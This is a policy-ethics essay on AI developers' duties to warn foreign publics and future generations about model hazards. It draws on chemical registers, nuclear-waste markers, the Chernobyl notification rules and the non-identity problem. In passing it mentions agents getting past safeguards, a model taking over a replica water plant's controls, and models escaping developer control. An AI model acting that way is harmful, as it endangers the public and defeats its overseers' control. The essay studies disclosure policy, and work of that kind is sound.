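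Critics can reply that a warning with no remedy only frightens people, and that people start to ignore warnings that come too often. Had someone published Boeing's chromium figure without checking it, parents at the elementary schools downwind would have been terrified over a mistake in a form. Proposition 65, another chemical warning law, which California voters approved in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Businesses can be sued for leaving out a warning, and posting a needless one costs them almost nothing, so the signs hang in car parks, hotels and cafés, and few people seem to notice them. From 2002 to 2011 the federal government published a colour-coded level for the threat of terrorism. It never fell below yellow, the middle of five colours, and gave people nothing in particular to do.

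These examples show why warnings shouldn't be vague or automatic, but they give little reason to withhold warnings altogether. A useful warning includes where the danger is, how serious it is and what the reader can do, and none of the three did that. People living beside a dangerous tank may still be afraid after a useful warning, and that fear may be reasonable because the danger is real.

Similar doubts apply to AI disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses the worry that disclosure rules may be easy for governments to adopt yet give consumers no protection they can act on. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* answers a related charge of "transparency washing" by arguing that public information makes accountability more likely through the combined efforts of governments, journalists, researchers and campaigners. The chemical register partly supports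 this argument.

### AI hazards with and without a fence line

In the water case, the people at risk are those who drink from plants that run one piece of software, much as the people at risk from a chlorine tank are those who live within reach of its gas. The water drinkers can store bottled water and press the plant's manager to dose the chlorine by hand until the software is repaired. The manager can do the most, so the developer or the government should tell her first, as the 2018 amendment requires for spills.

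A reading room would suit information that is dangerous in bulk but fairly harmless one fact at a time, such as a list of the water plants that run the software. A resident could show identification and learn about her own plant. A website that checked any address would be riskier, because an attacker could try one in every large city in an afternoon. The method of attack should not be kept in the reading room, because one reader with a good memory could memorize all of it.

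Graham and Miller trace the register's influence to standard figures, published at regular intervals for each named facility, which let people compare companies and follow them over time. AI developers could report how often their agents got past safeguards in the same way. California's first summary of AI incidents, due in 2027, will be anonymised and aggregated, so it won't push executives to improve their company's ranking. Publishing figures for named companies would also bring the register's problems, since companies would have an incentive to redefine what counts as an incident, and someone outside would have to check their counts.

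The comparison with chemical plants fails for the largest AI hazards. A plant's operator can use the size of the tank, the chemical and the wind to calculate how far a gas leak would travel. No comparable formula exists for a model that helps someone make a contagious virus or that escapes its developer's control, and everyone might be within reach. If so, the exposure criterion singles out no one, and warning the exposed means publishing to the world. If every developer published a worst-case notice saying that all of humanity is at risk, the notices would soon get as little attention as the warning signs in Californian car parks.

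People can't move out of range of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI. They can prepare a little for a pandemic, by storing food or masks, but hardly at all for a loss of control. Almost everything that would help them has to come from developers, health agencies and governments, so the case for telling the public rests mainly on what people can do together. To support that, a notice should describe what has changed since the last one, such as a model passing a danger threshold, and what decision is still open. People near a chemical plant share a council and a fire department that can act on what they learn, but people exposed to an engineered virus would live under nearly 200 governments, most of which have no authority over the company that made the model.

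## Foreign publics and the British testers asked to wait

Most of the people whom an American frontier model could harm live outside the United States. They didn't elect the government that reviews the model, and they have no right to hear what it finds. In September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. If a close ally with expert testers has to wait, people in India or Kenya can't count on the US government to warn them, and they may have to rely on what the companies tell them.

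### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. They are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anyone could use Fable, but only approved organisations, all of them American at first, could use Mythos, which has looser safeguards to suit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. On 9 September the press reported that Anthropic had not given the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) Mythos 5.1 to test before the launch. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

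Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist". Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that some people in Britain worried that only Washington would review frontier models in future. AISI still had some access, however. In the same week it tested OpenAI's Astra, despite the model's "critical" rating for hacking ability. It could presumably also use Fable 5.1 as an ordinary customer, but the safeguards would hide much of what the model can do.

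On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI released two GPT-6 models, and President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations. Two days later Politico revealed the White House request. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later refused to release the rules of the federal review. Stan also says that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

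The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

It is unclear when the policy began. Stan takes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had complied, which would mean that the White House made the request by 1 September. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) dates the request to late September and says that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 afterwards, which can't be right because the model launched on 1 September. The test of Astra fits the official's description only if American reviewers had already finished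 with that model. Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the rules of the federal review, which are unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists as unanswered whether those rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, though neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI provided better evidence of the change on 2 December, when it published results from its pre-release tests. By then it had tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November.

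Britain therefore lost perhaps six weeks of early access to some models. It may have lost less in practice, because AISI had suspended its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident with Mythos 5. The incident would have been a reasonable ground for withholding a stronger model from AISI for a while, but it wasn't the reason the official gave. The more lasting damage is that AISI now knows its access depends on Washington as well as on the companies.

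Americans can also lose a source of information about American models when British testers are shut out. On 4 August, AISI, a British government body, published its report on what the American model Mythos 5 had done in the July tests. The same day, American officials briefed companies on a review framework that they would not publish.

### What a briefing to Washington settles

A developer that briefs the US government can argue that it has told Americans, because their government acts as their agent. This argument has weak points even for Americans, and it doesn't apply to Britons, Indians or Kenyans. They didn't appoint the US government and can't vote it out, and it doesn't claim to act for them. However conscientious that government is, briefing it doesn't count as telling them.

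Washington could still pass the warning on, and with Britain it often would. But it would only be relaying the warning, so the developer would still owe it to foreigners until it reached them. A policy of securing American systems first deliberately delays the warning, which could leave foreigners less safe than if nobody had repaired anything. In the water case, an attacker could work out the flaw from the American repair and use it against a plant in Leeds or Nairobi that was still waiting. Software companies normally avoid this problem by releasing a repair everywhere at once, as Microsoft does with its monthly security updates.

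According to press reports, the request covered models, not findings about them. A developer could have kept its new model from AISI and still told the British government that the model had taken over a replica of a water plant's controls. It could not have cited the White House's request as a reason for staying silent, unless the unpublished rules also forbid such warnings.

The US government has legal power over the companies because they are American, but that doesn't show that Americans have a better claim to a warning. A government may reasonably put its own citizens first, but a company has staff, customers and investors in many countries. The companies must obey American law, although according to the available reports this was a request rather than a legal order.

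### The all-affected principle and its rival

People in Ohio and Nairobi whose water plants run the same software have the same claim to protection, but only the Americans have a right, as a matter of self-government, to hear about the risks early enough to object to the release.

The all-affected principle is one way to include a woman in Nairobi. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin defends a demanding version in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He argues that a democracy can't choose its voters by voting, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. Existing borders don't settle the question either, since they are mostly accidents of wars and treaties. Goodin thinks the best reason for letting people vote together is that the decisions affect them.

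The principle can't cover only the people whom a decision actually affects, because who they are depends on what the voters decide. The woman in Nairobi faces no risk from the model if the developer cancels the release, but someone may use it to poison her if the release goes ahead. Nobody could know whether she was entitled to a say until it was too late to give her one. Goodin concludes that the principle has to cover everyone whom any available option might affect, which for most decisions means nearly everyone in the world. Since no world electorate exists, Goodin also considers substitutes, such as international limits on what states may do to outsiders and compensation for those they harm.

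Critics argue that the principle must be wrong because it implies a world electorate. But including everyone is much easier to accept for disclosure than for voting. A company can publish a page about a product launch for the whole world to read, even though a worldwide vote on the launch isn't feasible. If people everywhere have even a weak claim to a say, such as a chance to protest or to press their own governments, they need that information first.

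The rival view is that people owe special duties to those with whom they share a state or do business. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that the full demands of justice apply only among people who live under the same state, because the state forces its rules on them in their name. On this view Kenyans have no claim to help govern an American company. But Nagel also holds that everyone owes everyone a minimum, including respect for the basic right not to suffer violence. It would be odd if that minimum allowed a company that knew its product could help poison a city to say nothing because the city was in Kenya. So even if the rival view is right, the woman in Nairobi is still owed a warning, though she has no say over the release.

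If developers owe disclosure only to the people they trade with, a Kenyan who subscribes to a chatbot has a claim that her neighbour lacks, and people in China and Russia, where Anthropic does not sell its models, have none. That rule is fair for information about a product, such as how often it gives wrong medical advice. It fails for catastrophes, because an event such as the poisoning of a water supply would harm subscribers and non-subscribers alike.

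In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988), Goodin also explains why people have special duties to fellow citizens, comparing these duties to a lifeguard's. Everyone on a beach has some duty to help a drowning swimmer, but rescues go better if one person has the job. In the same way, each state has the job of protecting the people within it. Other states still must not harm those people, and they have to help if that state fails to protect them.

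Goodin also notes that states sometimes have to treat foreigners better than their own citizens. For example, a state has more freedom to divert a river that stays inside its borders than one that flows into another country. Citizens who lose from one project may gain from the next, while foreigners mostly just lose. AI releases follow some of this pattern. An American resident who runs a small risk from a model also benefits from the jobs and tax revenue its developer provides, while a Kenyan who runs the same risk gets at most the use of the model.

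A simpler argument for disclosing risks to foreign publics doesn't require a world electorate. Britain decides whether its hospitals may use an American model, and Kenya decides how to protect its waterworks. British and Kenyan voters can't judge those decisions without facts that only the developer has. Their claim to disclosure rests on their own self-government rather than America's, and it covers at least the facts that bear on what their governments can do.

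### Governments as stand-ins for their own people

The British government is the obvious choice if a developer wants to warn one body on behalf of all Britons. It has the authority to receive the warning, and AISI has the expertise to understand it. Developers could also warn the governments of India, which set up its own AI safety institute in 2025, and Kenya, which helped found an international network of such institutes in 2024. Many other countries have no comparable body, and several dozen have no national team for computer emergencies. A warning to a ministry that can't use it does little for the people at risk, so the developer should also contact the plant operators in that country, or ask the software maker to. The maker knows who its customers are and can send them a fix in any country.

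Hostile governments are harder to warn safely, because they might use a warning to carry out an attack. But a developer can often warn them without revealing anything that would help with one. A 2015 directive already sets a similar rule for American spy agencies. When they learn of a specific plan to kill or kidnap someone, including a foreigner, they must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting that person. They may stay silent if a warning would endanger their sources.

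In March 2024 the United States privately warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. The American embassy also published an alert for US citizens that named concerts as a possible target. President Putin dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city. The private warning went to the government responsible for protecting those people, and it did not save them. Muscovites who read foreign news could at least have seen the public alert, but it covered only 48 hours and was two weeks old by the time of the attack, so it may not have saved anybody either.

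Some governments are a danger to their own citizens. Suppose a developer finds that its model can identify who wrote anonymous posts from their writing style. If the developer tells a government that jails its critics, it has told the people most likely to misuse the finding, when the critics are the ones who need the warning. Under agency law, telling that government wouldn't count as notifying the critics, because the developer would know the government was acting against them.

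Apple has faced this problem with spyware. Since 2021 it has sent warnings directly to iPhone users in more than 150 countries when it believes attackers have targeted them. In 2023 several Indian opposition politicians received messages that "state-sponsored attackers" might be targeting their phones. The Indian government denied any involvement, but if Apple had been required to send its warnings through governments, the politicians would have had to rely on the government they suspected to pass them on. Apple could warn people directly because it knew who its customers were and which of them were under attack. An AI developer doesn't know who drinks the water in Nairobi or posts anonymously in a dictatorship, so its direct warning would have to be public.

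An international body could spare developers from judging each government, but none has that job at present. The network of AI institutes compares methods of testing, and the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations created in 2025 assesses research. The World Health Organization is a useful model because its rules let it act on reports of an outbreak from sources other than the government concerned and then ask that government to confirm them. A company could report to a similar body for AI without going through Washington. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain was preparing in October to call for international regulation. But the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and Kommersant reports Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Companies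 could still warn a body that the American government opposed, but they would have reason to fear the consequences.

### What states already owe each other

States have dealt with cross-border dangers before, most famously after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had found radioactive dust on their shoes and Sweden had demanded an explanation. Poland's own monitoring stations picked up the radiation, and from 29 April Polish officials gave iodine to about 18 million people to protect their thyroids. An immediate Soviet warning would have let Poland start sooner, and iodine works best when people take it before exposure or within a few hours.

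Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished a broader set of rules, its articles on preventing transboundary harm.

| | 1986 convention | 2001 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A treaty, binding on the states that joined it | Not a treaty, though some of it overlaps with customary law |
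| When the duty begins | After an accident whose radiation could matter in another country | Before a dangerous activity starts, if an assessment finds a risk of significant harm abroad, including a small chance of disaster |
| Who hears | States that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency itself | States likely to be affected, and the public likely to be affected |
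| What they hear | Time, place and nature of the accident, its likely course, and measurements | The assessment and the technical information behind it |
| What may stay secret | The notifying state can supply information in confidence | Information vital to national security, and industrial secrets, but the state must still give as much as it can |

According to the commission's commentary, the public in question may be in another country. States have to ask for that public's views as well as inform it. If the activity needs a permit, the state should wait up to six months for the other state's reply before it decides. The International Court of Justice endorsed part of this scheme in a 2015 judgment on Costa Rica and Nicaragua. It held that a state whose assessment confirms a risk of significant harm to another state must notify and consult that state, where this is needed to work out how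 to prevent the harm.

Neither set of rules fits the water case well. The convention is about nuclear accidents, and nothing has yet gone wrong in the water case. The 2001 articles apply to risks, but only to those that arise from an activity's physical consequences. According to the commentary, they cover the risk that a weapons depot explodes but not the risk that someone fires the weapons in a war. A criminal who uses a model to attack a foreign waterworks is more like someone firing the weapons, while an AI agent that escapes from a test and damages systems abroad, without anyone wanting it to, is closer to the exploding depot.

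Both sets of rules also bind states, not companies. The nuclear convention covers accidents at private plants, but the state has to notify other states. This works because nuclear operators already have to tell their national regulator. The US government can't pass on a finding if no law requires the developer to report it, so an AI treaty modelled on the convention would need a domestic reporting law behind it.

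Much of the content could still apply to companies directly. A developer could treat possible harm abroad as reason enough to warn. Like the states in the nuclear convention, it could name a contact whom foreign officials can reach at any hour. The 2001 rule on secrecy also suits the water case, because the developer could withhold the steps of the attack but would still have to give foreign officials everything else they could use.

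Companies would resist the six-month wait most, because in 2026 a frontier model could be out of date by then. But foreign testers needn't add any delay. Under Executive Order 14409, American officials can have a model for up to 30 days before its early partners get it, and AISI could test it during the same period. An extra tester adds a risk of leaks, but testers can work on a model that stays on the developer's own computers. That removes most of the risk of theft, though a test could still go wrong.

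For now, the foreigners with the strongest right to disclosure from an American developer are those whose governments control a large market. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that sell there, wherever they are based, and OpenAI notified European authorities of the Hugging Face break-in. Kenya could pass the same law, but a developer could stop selling there and lose little revenue. Market size doesn't change what a country's people are owed, but governments of small markets have less power to demand disclosure.

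### What publication adds abroad

A public notice reaches foreigners without anyone's permission. In September Anthropic announced publicly that only American organisations had Mythos 5.1, and journalists asked what this meant for AISI. If Anthropic had told only the White House, Britons might have learned much later that their testers were waiting. Officials in small countries, whom no developer would think to call, can also learn from a public notice that there is something to ask about, and citizens can check what their own government did with a warning.

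Governments can block websites, so a public notice may not reach the people who need it most. Some news still gets through. For example, a Chinese news site covered AISI's December findings on monitoring.

A notice also has to make sense to the people it reaches. In 1971 Iraq imported tens of thousands of tonnes of seed grain coated with a mercury fungicide. The exporters had printed warnings on the sacks in foreign languages, and some sacks had a skull and crossbones, which many farmers did not understand. Families baked bread with the grain. Hospitals admitted more than 6,500 people for mercury poisoning, and 459 of them died.

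Developers publish their system cards in English, and few people in Nairobi or Lucknow would read hundreds of pages in any language. A company whose model writes good Swahili and Hindi can't claim that translation is too expensive, though it should pay a native speaker to check the result. Posting the translation on its website wouldn't be enough, since people in these cities are more likely to hear about a danger from the radio, a local newspaper or their water company. In the water case, the developer could send a one-page notice to news agencies and water utilities abroad on the day it publishes the English system card. The notice would say that a new AI model can attack the controls of some water plants, when the company plans to release it, and whom to contact with questions or objections. It wouldn't need to name the software before the repair was ready.

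## Future people and the marking of nuclear waste

A developer can get a notice to a water company in Nairobi within a day, but it has no such way to warn people who aren't born yet, although some hazards will last long enough to endanger them. Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for longer than anyone else, because some of their waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Their experience might help others design warnings that last, but it doesn't settle whether anyone owes future people a warning, which philosophers disagree about.

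### Markers for 10,000 years

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, near Carlsbad in New Mexico, holds waste from American nuclear weapons production in a bed of salt about 650 metres underground. Federal rules limit how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years and require the most permanent markers practicable. The waste could credibly escape only if somebody drilled or dug into it by mistake. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, asked 13 experts to design the markers. The experts, who included anthropologists, linguists, astronomers and materials scientists, worked in two separate teams.

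Both teams planned messages in layers. A visitor who couldn't read anything should still see that people had built something there. Simple texts and pictures would warn that the site was dangerous, and longer texts would explain what was there, who had left it and when. Stone chambers would hold tables, maps and diagrams for scientists. One team wanted the main texts in the six languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with blank space for later people to add their own language. A star chart would help readers work out how long ago the site had closed. Both teams chose cheap materials so that people would have little reason to take the markers.

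The teams disagreed about whether the site itself should frighten people. Team A proposed jagged banks of earth radiating from an empty centre, and carved faces showing horror and sickness. The best-known image from its work, a field of giant spikes called the Landscape of Thorns, wasn't the design it finally recommended. Team B wanted a plain, functional design with granite monoliths, more pictures, and a central building where visitors could learn what lay below.

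Neither team wanted the messages to exaggerate the danger. Team B argued that all people have a right to know the possible effects of what they do, and that a reader who found one false statement might not believe the rest. It also wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste. If the warning covered a much larger area, someone might drill there, find nothing, and ignore the other markers.

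The experts then estimated that their markers had at least an 85% chance of remaining recognisable for 500 years, and between a 40% and 85% chance of remaining so for 10,000. People would probably stop understanding the messages sooner. For people looking for minerals in 10,000 years' time with less technology than ours, Team A's members put the chance of reading a surviving message correctly at anywhere from 1% to 50%. Team B agreed on 30%, and gave the markers a 40% chance of surviving in such a society, which makes a 12% chance that a message would both survive and be read correctly. These are guesses about societies nobody can predict, and the spread within Team A shows how little evidence the experts had.

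### The case for forgetting the site

An earlier panel had imagined who might live in the area over the same 10,000 years, and two of its four teams advised against marking the site at all because markers would attract the curious. Their concern was reasonable. Robbers emptied most of the royal tombs in Egypt's Valley of the Kings, but Tutankhamun's kept nearly all its contents until 1922, largely because rubble had hidden the entrance and people had forgotten it. Team B replied that companies were already mining and drilling for oil near the New Mexico site, so people would come looking for resources even if the site was unmarked.

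Letting people forget where nuclear waste was buried was once a respectable policy in several countries. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), which reports on seven years of work by an international group, rejects this policy because forgetting can't be brought about deliberately, people are tempted by hidden things, and governments have to keep track of material that could be used in bombs. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, workers buried radioactive waste between 1945 and 1975 in a place that then seemed remote, and left it unmarked to avoid attention. People later dug into it while excavating for something else.

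The agency also draws on 21 landfills and contaminated sites where people lost track of the waste and later faced pollution and a costly clean-up. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers would never have noticed a site that everyone forgot and nobody disturbed. Still, hiding a hazard relies on nobody ever wanting the land, and at Hanford that approach failed within a few decades.

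The agency group's second reason for keeping records is that future people may want to decide for themselves what to do with the waste, including whether to dig it up. It therefore recommends informing them instead of scaring them off. It lists 35 methods, from archives and time capsules to local history societies, and advises using many at once in case some fail. One is a short file for readers without special knowledge, and another is a larger set of essential technical records. Some methods, such as stone markers, are meant to reach readers in the far future directly, while others rely on each generation to teach the next.

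### The non-identity problem

The objection that future people don't exist yet is weak. A man who hides a bomb in a school with a timer set for ten years wrongs the pupils it injures, including those born after he hid it. The harder objection is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, a community chooses an energy policy that raises its standard of living a little and leaves buried nuclear waste behind. Many centuries later an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about 40.

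The policy also affected who was born, because people took different jobs, met different partners and had children at different times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains, even a small delay in conception will very probably produce a different child. After enough generations, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy. The victims had lives worth living, so the policy doesn't seem to have made any of them worse off. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for someone, the community did nothing wrong, a conclusion few philosophers can accept.

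An AI developer could use the same argument. A model with hundreds of millions of users affects when people meet, move house and have children. If the water model left behind a danger that made a woman ill in 2176, the developer's heirs could tell her that she would never have been born without the release.

One response is to drop the idea that a wrong needs a victim and say that the community should have brought about the future in which people's lives went better, whoever they were. On that view, the developer still ought to leave a warning but doesn't owe it to the woman, just as nobody owes charity to one particular person. The simplest theory of this kind adds up everyone's well-being, which implies that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one, a conclusion Parfit called repugnant.

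Another response is that people have duties to whoever will fill a certain role. A school's fire officer has to protect next year's pupils, although she doesn't know who will enrol and her own reputation may affect who does. The philosopher Caspar Hare defends duties of roughly this kind, such as a duty to "my future child", whichever child that turns out to be. But Martin (2024) notes in *Navigating Nonidentity* that Hare doesn't hold that a parent who fails in this duty wrongs the particular child who is born.

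Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, tries to show that a community can wrong future people by putting them at risk. He starts from a driver who speeds past a child on a bicycle and misses her, but still wrongs her by exposing her to the risk. Kumar argues that risk always depends on a general description, such as "a person on this street", and never on everything that is true of one individual. So a policy can put "people who live in the further future" at risk before anyone knows who they will be. On his contractualist view, people in that position could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the policy, so those who eventually occupy it can say that the community wronged them.

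Parfit answered this sort of claim by arguing that someone glad to be alive would waive any right that her birth had violated. Kumar replies that being glad to exist doesn't settle whether the people who took the risk showed proper regard for those who would bear it. He also thinks it matters that the duty is owed to someone. Duties to particular people normally take priority over general reasons to do good, so if only the living are owed anything, protecting their jobs could too easily outweigh protecting the climate for people in 200 years.

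Martin objects that reasons belong to actual people, not to types. If an employer and an employee want quite different things from what their roles suggest, their real reasons should decide what they owe each other. The actual woman in 2176 has no reason to reject the release that led to her birth, so it doesn't matter that a typical future person would have one.

This objection is stronger against a complaint about the release than against one about the missing warning. The woman may be glad that the developer released the model and still have good reason to want its test results. The decision to keep a file might also change who is born 150 years later. But whoever holds the file in 2176 can still show it to her or shred it, and by then she exists and can be wronged like anyone else. The non-identity problem therefore applies mainly to the duty to make the record and keep it for the first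 few decades.

The legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss avoids the problem by giving the rights to whole generations. Her *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) treats them as group rights, which a generation holds whoever its members turn out to be. The National Academies' *Sustaining Our Water Resources* (1993) lists her three principles, under which each generation must conserve options, quality and access for the next. Access means that people can use what earlier generations left them. She had natural and cultural resources in mind, but knowledge of a hazard can reasonably be included, since people alive today inherited knowledge of poisons and diseases. The weak point is her assumption that a generation is the kind of group that can hold rights. If only organised groups can, as Adina Preda thinks, a generation has none, because it never meets and has no clear beginning or end.

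### Children alive now

These questions about future people don't arise for a child who is five years old today, because she already exists and the release can't have affected whether she was born. A developer that endangers her wrongs her as it would an adult. For now, her parents can receive a warning and act on it for her. When she grows up, she will also have her own claim, as a citizen, to know what the company found in 2026 and what her government did about it.

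Telling parents about a hazard may not be enough to keep their children informed. In 1953 the Hooker Chemical company sold a filled waste dump at Love Canal, in Niagara Falls, New York, to the local school board for a dollar, with a warning about the chemicals in the deed. The board built a school there and sold off part of the land. Many of the families who later bought houses nearby learned about the waste only in the 1970s, when it came up in their gardens and basements.

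The developer, or whoever takes over its records, can tell this child directly when she turns 18 in 2039, provided the records still exist. Under current AI rules, the records may be gone by then.

| Rule | What the company must keep | For how long | Age by then of a child who is five at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Unredacted versions of its published documents | 5 years | 10 |
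| EU Code of Practice | Data on serious incidents | At least 5 years | 10 |
| EU Code of Practice | Safety documentation for a model | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market | 15 |
| US workplace safety rules, for comparison | Records of employees' exposure to toxic substances | At least 30 years | 35 |

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have made companies keep their test results for as long as a model was in use plus five years. Amendments later brought the law closer to California's. None of the AI rules in the table requires a company to publish anything when the retention period ends, so it can delete the files. The workplace rule has a longer retention period because some diseases take decades to appear. An AI hazard could also emerge slowly, for example if a model planted a flaw in software that nobody replaced for 20 years.

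Developers themselves have promised little. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. That would let someone repeat a test in 2050, but the company made no similar promise about its unpublished test results.

### What to keep and when to release it

A developer that took this duty seriously would start with its records, because people in the distant future can learn only from what others have kept. It would keep its results, its incident reports and everything it had redacted, along with the reasons for the redactions. It would also have to record how it got the results. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes a Hungarian waste facility whose operators had to repeat old measurements because nobody had noted how earlier staff had processed the data. A note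 that "the model attacked the plant in three of ten attempts" will mean little in 2060 without the version of the model, the state of its safeguards, the instructions and the scoring. The agency would also have the developer record the history of the decision, which for a model means who approved the release and what the objectors said.

The argument for forgetting is stronger for dangerous AI findings than it was for nuclear waste. A marker at a waste site doesn't give anyone plutonium, but a file with the steps for making a virus is itself the hazard, and every copy could leak. The advice to make many copies therefore suits a plain account of what the company found, while one or two well-guarded copies are better for the method. For a pathogen, it may be best to destroy the method and keep a record of having done so.

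Most withheld findings don't need permanent secrecy. The company could release the method of the chlorine attack once the last plant has replaced the software, or on a fixed date if nobody can tell when that has happened. Long delays have precedents, such as the US government's release of individual census returns after 72 years. But deadlines slip when the people holding the secrets can extend them. A 1992 law required the government to release its records on the Kennedy assassination by October 2017 unless the president certified that harm would follow, and two presidents postponed parts of the release. An AI company should therefore have to convince an outside body that each extension is justified and publish the reason. In the meantime, a public ledger of hashes like Anthropic's would guard against tampering.

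Companies also fail, merge and lose interest. American workplace rules require an employer that closes to hand its exposure records to its successor. AI developers could do the same, with a sealed copy in a national archive in case there is no successor. For longer periods, a 1984 paper by the linguist Thomas Sebeok is useful. It is remembered mostly for proposing an "atomic priesthood" that would guard the truth about nuclear waste and spread superstition to keep everyone else away, but it also sensibly suggested that each generation plan no more than about three generations ahead and then update the message. An archive that reviewed its AI files every 25 years could convert old formats and reconsider what should stay secret at the same time.

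### Someone to speak for them

Future people can't ask for an archive or complain when one closes. Since 2016, Wales has had an official who does something similar on their behalf. The Future Generations Commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long term and make recommendations, which the bodies must follow or publish reasons for not following. The commissioner's *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow* calls Wales the only country with such a post in statute, and credits it with influencing policy on transport, education and health. The Welsh minister Hutt (2026), replying to the commissioner's latest recommendations, also praised the office and called the act that created it central to the government's work. Both the office and the minister have an interest in presenting the act as a success.

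The commissioner's strategy includes AI, but the act covers Welsh public bodies, so the commissioner couldn't demand a file from OpenAI or Anthropic. A body with that power could hold the sealed copies, decide on extensions, and object before a company destroyed anything. Its authority would resemble that of a court-appointed guardian, whom the child doesn't choose and who may act only for her good. But a guardian has to account to the child when she grows up, while a representative of people in 2176 will be dead long before they can question what he did. The body should therefore have no power to waive the duty or accept a catastrophic risk on their behalf. It would also need protection from closure. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse about five years later.

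### If nobody is left to warn

Every method so far requires a reader. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, the archive would be useless, and the non-identity problem would take an odder form, because no future people would exist to be wronged. In a footnote, Kumar considers a similar case, in which a community adopts the risky policy and nobody turns out to exist in the further future. He says the choice was wrong but wronged no one.

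Developers would then owe a warning about extinction only to the living, since no one else could receive it. The living would also be the victims, unless extinction came slowly, through falling births for instance. A developer that found its model might cause extinction would therefore owe the warning to more than eight billion people, because all of them would be exposed to the risk. The lives that would never begin make the warning more important on the view that adds up everyone's well-being, but they add nothing on the rival view, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On both views, the same people should hear the warning.

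Developers would have to disclose the risk now. Delaying the release of a dangerous method is fair when the people who must wait will be there to read it. A company can't seal evidence that it may lose control of a model for 25 years and say that it has disclosed the risk, because the file is useful only if the risk never materialises.

If a catastrophe left survivors without today's technology, a company's files on rented servers would be no help to them. The New Mexico teams designed for such readers, which is why they chose stone. In 2020 the software platform GitHub stored a copy of much of the world's open-source code on film in a disused coal mine in the Arctic, to last 1,000 years. A few pages of plain text about what an AI model could do would take up very little room beside it.
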